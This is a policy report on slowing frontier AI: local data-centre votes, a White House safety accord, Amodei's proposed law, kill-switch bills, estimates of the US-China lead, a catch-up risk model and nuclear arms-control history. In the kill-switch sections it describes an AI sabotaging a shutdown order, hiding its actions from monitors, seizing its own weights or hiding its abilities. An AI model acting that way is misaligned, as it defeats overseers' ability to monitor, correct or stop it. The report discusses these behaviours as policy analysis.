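Local voters may do more to slow AI training than the US federal government or the EU has, though few of them were trying to. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

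A town can refuse a data centre without AI experts or access to a company's secrets, because it has clear authority over the use of its land and a data centre is hard to build unnoticed. A refusal can last for years, but it affects only future construction. How much it delays AI as a whole depends on how many other places also refuse and whether other sites can supply enough electricity.

These votes probably matter more as a signal to politicians. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

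### The White House accord

Trump preferred promises to rules. On 29 September 2026 he and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. The others were Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

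1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure its models do not hack other systems by accident.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
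4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. But each can choose its own auditor, and the accord has no common testing method, as Business Standard points out. It creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

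A company could comply with every layer of the accord and still develop AI as fast as it liked, because the accord doesn't limit training, impose a waiting period or require anyone to stop if a particular result occurs. The accord might slow a company indirectly if an auditor found a fault that took months to fix and the board insisted on fixing it before going further. It could also give officials better information than press releases do, though auditors don't have to report to the government.

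Amodei welcomed the accord but thinks voluntary promises are too fragile, since one company that broke its word could put the public at risk. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his proposals, lists this among his reasons for wanting a law.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has also penalised a company for seeking limits on how the Pentagon uses its AI. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials can use to keep a supplier out of defence work.

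Anthropic challenged the decision in court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

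This dispute was about how a customer may use a model, so it neither sped up nor slowed training directly. But it made restraint riskier for AI companies, because one that refuses the government could now lose defence contracts, and perhaps the business of other defence contractors, to a less scrupulous rival.

The ruling is also hard to reconcile with proposals for an emergency off switch. A developer that can throttle or disable its model in a crisis has the kind of influence that the Pentagon objected to. A law could resolve this by specifying who may use the switch and when, but the military would probably want an exemption, which would make its systems the hardest to stop.

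### Amodei's outline for a law

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation covering frontier developers. Anthropic had previously asked for much less. In an earlier essay, he wrote that safety advocates had mostly pursued transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs, because few policymakers would have accepted more.

The first three principles would mainly give the government information. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally, and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and the government could block a release. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would become compulsory.

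The fourth principle is a speed limit. After training a more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

Under the fifth principle, the government could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. This power could cause the longest delay of anything in the outline, because development would resume only when the safeguards were good enough.

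Unlike an order to stop, a waiting period begins automatically, so officials do not have to recognise the danger first. But it has a fixed length and applies equally to safe and unsafe models. In the forecasts described earlier, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety group, thinks the plan would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from speeding up dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

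Governments could use a power to block training for as long as the danger lasted, but they would need measurements of that danger, which may not exist. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. If they are right, companies could pass inadequate tests and carry on "with a stamp of approval". Judging the danger is hardest before a training run, because the model doesn't exist yet. Officials might get around this by setting low thresholds and requiring developers to prove their models are safe, but that would also block some harmless models, and the companies would certainly object.

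Amodei wants the federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would also remain liable for the damage they cause, even if they followed all the rules.

### Would the companies write their own rules?

An older objection to such plans, made by Trump's adviser David Sacks, is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators and uses them against newcomers. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in August 2026 he called a proposed body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait in line for approval and China would win. He also called Amodei's November outline "regulatory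 capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Sacks complains that approval takes time and that regulation would favour whoever helped to design it. Supporters of pacing want the delay, so the first complaint is a disagreement about whether to slow down. They should also worry about regulation favouring the people who helped to design it.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, expands on this second complaint. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Audits cost roughly the same for any company, so large ones can afford them more easily. Liability grows with the harm a product does, and the article says that it would cost Anthropic more and that Amodei's September essay left it out for this reason. It also points to financial and personal ties between Anthropic's investors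 and the safety groups that would supply the auditors, including METR.

Some of these objections can be answered. Amodei's November outline keeps liability in full. The main bills in Congress would cover only very large developers, so most start-ups would be exempt. Meta, which Townhall names as the competitor with the most to lose, reported more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits. The waiting period might also hurt a leading company more than its rivals, since the best new model is the most useful for research.

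It is less certain that that company would be Anthropic. Google's newest Gemini ranked first on one index of coding agents in November, and some critics suspected Anthropic of wanting a legal pause to catch up. A waiting period could still work if Anthropic's motive were bad, but a bad motive would be a reason to look carefully at the details it asks for.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes Amodei's essay and agrees with many of its proposals, but he says that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported just one federal bill. That draft, which the industry wrote in October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

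Dave Karpf also distrusts the companies, but wants more government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that this is no reason to let Amodei design the rules. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors are effective, he argues, because the law puts them in the bank and the bank faces heavy fines. An evaluator who works at Anthropic by invitation has no such backing. Karpf writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so a poorly paid evaluator will eventually apply for one, while a well-paid evaluator will depend on the company's money. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

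Amodei's outline partly answers this objection, because evaluators would have legal authority, but it leaves open who would choose and pay them. One solution is to copy bank regulation. National banks pay fees to a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which hires its own examiners and decides where to send them. A similar system, funded by AI developers, would stop a company from picking a friendly auditor. Auditors could still hope for a job at the company later, though, and a government salary would strengthen that hope.

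Sacks and Karpf both distrust rules written by the people who must obey them, but they propose different alternatives. Sacks relies on competition and product liability, which work best when a court can trace the harm to one product and the company can afford to pay for it. A catastrophe would meet neither condition, so Karpf's proposal fits the danger better if the government can find capable staff.

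### Could Congress give the government a power to stop?

Lawmakers have proposed several versions of such a power.

| Proposal | What it would allow | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a company to limit, slow or shut down a system | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Co-sponsor revising it |
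| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies would have to build an off switch, and would decide when to use it | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate plan | The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could go to court | Talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until federal rules exist | Introduced in September |

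The AI Kill Switch Act sets out the most detailed powers. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could act if a system sabotaged an order to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. They could also act if unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They would normally begin with a mild measure, such as cutting the system's computing power, and the company would carry out the order itself. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

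The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, the incident that gave it momentum. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, and one of the OpenAI models was an unreleased prototype. A company's most advanced internal models, which matter most for recursive self-improvement, could therefore remain outside the law until release.

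Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could act fast enough even in a case the bill did cover. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also predicts that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His objection about speed is strong for an attack that takes hours but weaker for a model that misbehaves over weeks. In either case, a company that has practised shutting down its system will be quicker.

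The FRONTIER Act would apply earlier, to development itself, and create a senior official for AI security who could license outside assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the commerce secretary would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and if a system hid its abilities, that proof might come too late. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is adding rules on disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted the changes.

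The Senate has had less success. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his off-switch bill by unanimous consent, but a single objection from Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The more ambitious talks among the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

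The Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules because he considers existing powers adequate, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). To override a veto with every member voting, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Ted Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, hopes to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bills not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

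## How long could one country slow down before a rival caught up?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of an American lead on safety work only makes sense if the lead is long enough. A lead is the time since the leader was at its rival's current level. A slowdown is limited by catch-up time, which is how long the rival would need to reach the level where the leader stopped. Catch-up time can be longer than the lead, because a leader that stops gives its rival nothing new to copy. It can be shorter if the rival's own research is speeding up.

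### How large is the American lead?

President Trump said in January 2026 that the United States leads China "by a lot" (PolitiFact, *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*), and he said so again at the United Nations in September (Republic World, *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*). Specialists usually estimate the lead in months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that Chinese models were six months behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected a Chinese company to match each new best American model in roughly six to 18 months.

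Several groups have tried to measure the gap. Most give models the same tests and then look up when a leading model first reached a follower's current score.

- **Three months, overall.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 3 December it had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.
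- **Four months, overall.** Epoch AI, a research group, found this average lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones in the first part of 2026.
- **Six to seven months, in cybersecurity.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives this figure for October, when the best open-weight model at such tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- **Eight months, across five fields.** CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
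- **2.7 percent.** This is the performance gap from the Stanford AI Index that Qi cites.

The Stanford figure is a difference in scores, so it doesn't measure the gap in months. A small difference can also hide a larger gap in ability when every good model gets nearly full marks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent on competition mathematics problems. But on a private test of translating programs from one language to another, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

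The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement between the other estimates. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind rather than eight. Developers can tune a model for well-known public tests, and the questions sometimes leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers whose software has bugs.

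The gap also varies by skill. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome, lists scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 percent to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. It trailed Astra by 39.4 to 65.8 on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, and by 20.7 to 42.4 on ExploitGym, a hacking test.

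Part of the cybersecurity gap is deliberate. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The finished model solved 81 percent of the problems in one of the company's hacking tests, while a version without this restriction solved 90.5 percent. Moonshot could therefore close some of the gap by changing this policy.

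The measured lag also depends on the date. When Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, Raschka's method put it 64 days behind. The lag has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until the next good open-weight release. CAISI's test is even older and predates Kimi K3, which in July upset many assumptions about the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a website that users see.

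Finally, most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The comparison works fairly well for now because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. But if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the open-weight figures would overstate how far it was behind the American frontier.

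### Released models and internal ones

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos from February to June 2026. If a Chinese company had matched it in September, a comparison of release dates would have put that company three months behind, even though Anthropic had the model seven months earlier.

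Chinese developers also have private models. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and it must have had a working version before that. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two companies has waited longer, so the lead in internal models could be larger or smaller than the lead in released ones.

The internal lead matters more for a slowdown, because developers use their internal models to build the next ones. A government that looked only at released models could also misjudge its own policy. If it held back American releases, the measured lead would shrink even if American companies were moving further ahead in private.

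### A model of the leader and the follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long a rival would take to catch up, given the size of the leading country's lead. The scenario covers a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. At full speed, the leading country gets through it in 18 months. The leader's progress depends on three things.

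1. Compute doubles every six months, even if the country slows down. Developers divide it between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety.
2. Capability rises faster when developers use more compute and when they already have better models to help them. Quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed. With the same compute, research at the end of the period is ten times as fast as at the start. The first half of the scale therefore takes about 15 months and the second half only about three.
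3. Safety knowledge builds up and continues to protect later models. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Some of it comes from capable models in use and accumulates every month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause immediately ends the danger from training, and safety research during the pause reduces both kinds of danger.

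The follower is a second country that starts six months behind and always goes at full speed. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader. In words, the follower's speed is the speed of its own research plus a fixed share of the remaining gap. In symbols, with *F* for the leader's capability and *B* for the follower's:

d*B*/d*t* = *a* · *e*^(*γt*) · *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) + *δ* · max(*F* − *B*, 0)

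The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a*, grows with the follower's research capacity at rate *γ*, and also gets a boost, *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0), as the follower's models improve. The part after the plus sign is diffusion, which closes a share *δ* of the gap each month and stops when the follower catches up. Gan's calibration sets *δ* at 10.6 percent.

### Why a six-month lead could last a year

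Suppose the leader stops at the beginning of the takeoff period. At first the follower advances as fast as before, since it still has a lot to learn from the leader. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to copy, and by the end it relies almost entirely on its own research.

In Gan's simplified version of the model, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. If the gap is 100 points when the leader stops, a follower that had kept pace from six months behind must have been gaining about 16.7 points a month. If diffusion supplied 80 percent of that gain, Gan's formula gives the following path.

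| Months after the leader stops | Gap left (points) | Gain from own research (points a month) | Gain from diffusion (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. If none of its progress came from diffusion, it would keep its original speed and catch up in six months. In the full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, catching up takes 12 months only if diffusion supplies 81 percent of its initial progress.

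Gan got the 81 percent by taking the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculating what share would make both true, not by measuring how much China copies. In the simplified version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

If the follower relies more on its own research, the leader has less time. If diffusion accounts for 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, a follower six months behind catches up in 7.6 months. If it has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months.

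If catching up took twice as long as the lead, current estimates of a three-to-eight-month lead would give the United States about six to 16 months. This range is very rough because Gan's scenario starts with more capable AI than today's and the lead in internal models is unknown. Only the upper end would include the extra year that Amodei hopes for.

### When caution at home makes the world less safe

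In Gan's calibration, a leading country that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for a long time, because the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed when the two have the same capability. The leader could cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to about 0.85 percent and still finish first, after 47 months instead of 18.

But staying ahead would not make the world much safer. If the leader kept its safety research at the usual 5 percent, the chance of a catastrophe would still be 72 percent, compared with 80 percent in a full-speed race. Most of the danger would come from the follower, which would spend years with highly capable AI and weaker safety research. The leader would also have almost no lead left by the end.

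Gan compares several rules that the leading country might adopt while the follower races. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world and whose AI would cause it. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| What the leader does | World's risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Limits the danger in any month | 97% | 49% | 47% |
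| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives the compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

Without a follower, the limit on monthly danger would lower the leader's risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68 percent. With a follower, both rules still make the leader's AI safer, but they raise the world's risk because most of the delay comes late in the takeoff period, when models are very capable and the danger is high in every month. The delay gives the follower time to catch up, so the world has two highly dangerous AI programmes instead of one, and the follower's has had less safety research.

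A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period. The leader spends more of the extra time at low levels of capability, where mistakes are less dangerous, and reaches the high levels with more safety knowledge.

The 60- to 90-day waiting period in Amodei's proposed law resembles the rule about older models. If the United States adopted the wait alone and China raced, it might make American AI safer but the world less safe. The harm would depend on how long the wait was and whether China could use the time to catch up.

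The difference between the two 12-month pauses, 29 percent and 71 percent, supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on using the lead to work on safety, because time by itself reduces risk much less. A company that used a pause to sell more of its existing models would gain revenue but miss most of the possible reduction in risk.

However, the figures in the table depend on the generous assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff period. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI to protect everyone. If the follower's programme continued and remained dangerous, one country's 12-month pause with safety research would lower the world's risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

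Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. Several of the main numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements: the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, and that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the risk of catastrophe even with a well-timed pause by the leader would be 49 percent rather than 29 percent. Gan's reasoning about early and late delays is more useful than the percentages.

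### Could export controls lengthen the lead?

A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. These gains are modest for such drastic measures, and the calculation doesn't include what the measures would cost or whether they would work.

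American law bars Nvidia from selling China its most powerful chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that there was "a really big difference" in the quality and quantity of the chips each country could make. But smugglers have got advanced chips into China, and in January 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chips there.

China has caught up considerably despite the controls. According to DW, its lag in the most advanced AI has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a lag in cyber ability of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The trend is less clear for general ability, where Epoch AI put the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

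China might have caught up even faster without the controls, so its progress does not show that they failed. The controls may also have changed what Chinese companies build. DW reports that the companies responded to the restrictions by concentrating on many "good enough" open models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. A country can partly make up for a shortage of chips by using the ones it has more efficiently.

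Chip controls could matter more than they have so far if AI takes over AI research, as in a scenario like Gan's. A developer would then need chips both to train models and to run many of them as researchers. Even if a country with fewer chips copied the leader's best model, it would have fewer copies working on the next one.

Chinese companies have also avoided the controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department limited this remote access in November, but it is too early to judge the effect because the models released so far were mostly trained under the old rules. Two months before the limits, while officials were still studying the problem, Kyle Chan told NDTV that enforcement would mean some monitoring of data centres in several countries, including Japan, and would be "a matter of degrees and effort". The United States also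 needs help from governments in Southeast Asia, many of which it alienated with its tariffs in 2025.

### Could the United States stop Chinese companies from copying?

Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, is one form of diffusion. It lets a follower avoid paying the full cost of discovering how to build the rival model's abilities. In July the Trump administration said it would investigate whether Chinese companies were doing this with American models, according to Prokerala's *US ahead of China in AI* (2026). By mid-September it had not sanctioned any company for distillation, though members of Congress were considering penalties.

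That month Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as its own. This would be closer to unauthorised resale than to distillation, although Moonshot could also train on the answers. China called the recent American accusations groundless and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted on them.

Blocking Chinese users is difficult. NDTV reports that merchants on the Chinese shopping site Taobao sell ready-made Claude accounts and pass customers' questions through servers in other countries. But the Chinese government has its own reason to stop this trade, because Chinese users are sending data to a foreign company. The government might reduce this kind of diffusion without any agreement with the United States.

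It is hard to tell how much of China's progress depends on copying. Moonshot's scores suggest that it does substantial research of its own. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.1 by nearly eight points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which would be surprising if Moonshot had only imitated American models. ITHome reports that Moonshot also trained the model through trial and error on tasks in hundreds of fields. Moonshot could still have distilled a rival's model first and then improved on it.

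How long the United States could pause depends partly on whether Chinese companies mostly copy American work or do their own research. If they mostly copy, as some American officials say, they would slow down soon after American companies stopped giving them anything new. The officials' claim therefore implies that the United States could pause for longer. If Chinese companies mostly do their own research, action against distillation would gain little time, and a pause would have to be short.

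Besides distillation, Chinese developers learn from published papers, researchers who change jobs and open-weight American models such as Ergo. Halving diffusion would probably require limiting some of these channels too, which would also slow American research.

### What do these measures cost?

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as precision-guided missiles and drones. NDTV reports that Xi used this advantage to make Trump retreat from tariffs above 100 percent. Xi also blocked a proposed American rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under sanctions. Under a truce reached in 2025, China keeps exporting rare earths and the United States charges lower tariffs. Chan points out that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components, so a serious trade dispute could slow AI development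 in both countries.

China is also trying to make the controls irrelevant. Trump was willing to sell it Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing avoided them to build up its own chip industry. Huawei, Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor, has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. If Chinese manufacturers eventually make enough good chips, the United States will lose most of its ability to slow China this way. The controls may therefore give the United States more time now but leave it with less time later.

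Export controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told NDTV that China wants the United States to remove export controls and other "containment measures" if it wants cooperation on AI. He thinks talks on sensitive technology require political trust first. Chinese commentators already describe pacing itself as containment, and they can cite each new restriction as another example.

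The opposite argument is that the controls give China a reason to negotiate. Xi met Trump three days after the November restrictions, and the United States could offer to relax some of them in return for a verified slowdown. But the additional chips would let China catch up sooner if the agreement failed, which would leave the United States less time to respond.

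## What did earlier agreements to restrain dangerous technologies achieve?

On current estimates, one country could stop AI development for at most a little over a year before its rival caught up, so a longer slowdown needs the rival's agreement. Rivals have made such agreements before. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. On this definition, two governments need only a shared interest, such as survival, to cooperate, and they don't have to trust each other or give up their rivalry.

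### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Less than a year after the United States tested the first atomic bomb, it offered to put the technology under international control. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, designed the scheme with its consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone could not stop cheating, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

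The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no right of veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then walked out. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect and then discuss how to check compliance.

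Each side asked the other to take the first risk, and neither wanted a deal enough to compromise. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspections. American officials relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and one of their war plans assumed that the United States would probably be the only country with atomic weapons until 1956. On 31 December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it.

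The plan never took effect, so no inspections took place and no country was bound by its terms. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The combined US and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or leaders who were much more afraid of an arms race. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' related conclusion that a country will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in a rival's technological advantage. Chinese commentators have made the same objection to Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown under tighter chip controls.

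### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

The Soviet Union had largely caught up with the United States by the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. It increased its intercontinental missiles from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 in 1967, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The United States still had more bombers and warheads.

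The United States and the Soviet Union could now destroy each other, and extra missiles brought little usable power. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, adds that the United States could not afford a faster arms race during the Vietnam War. President Nixon was unenthusiastic about arms control and told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he "couldn't care less" about SALT, but he signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

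- The Interim Agreement froze land-based missile silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. A nationwide shield would have weakened the other side's ability to retaliate and given it a reason to build more missiles.

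The two countries checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. The ABM Treaty banned the development of several kinds of missile defence, but both sides understood the ban to start with field tests because neither could see what happened in the other's laboratories, as the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains.

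The limits mostly held. The best-known violation was a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States raised the matter in autumn 1983 and publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984. Soviet leaders admitted the breach in 1989.

However, the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and the United States had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that leaving such missiles out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon and Kissinger left them out anyway because they expected to stay ahead. The Soviet Union began to deploy similar missiles in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. A limit on the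 size of AI training runs could likewise push developers to work harder on better algorithms.

The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but both countries kept to its limits while they negotiated a successor. The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it to build defences against smaller hostile states.

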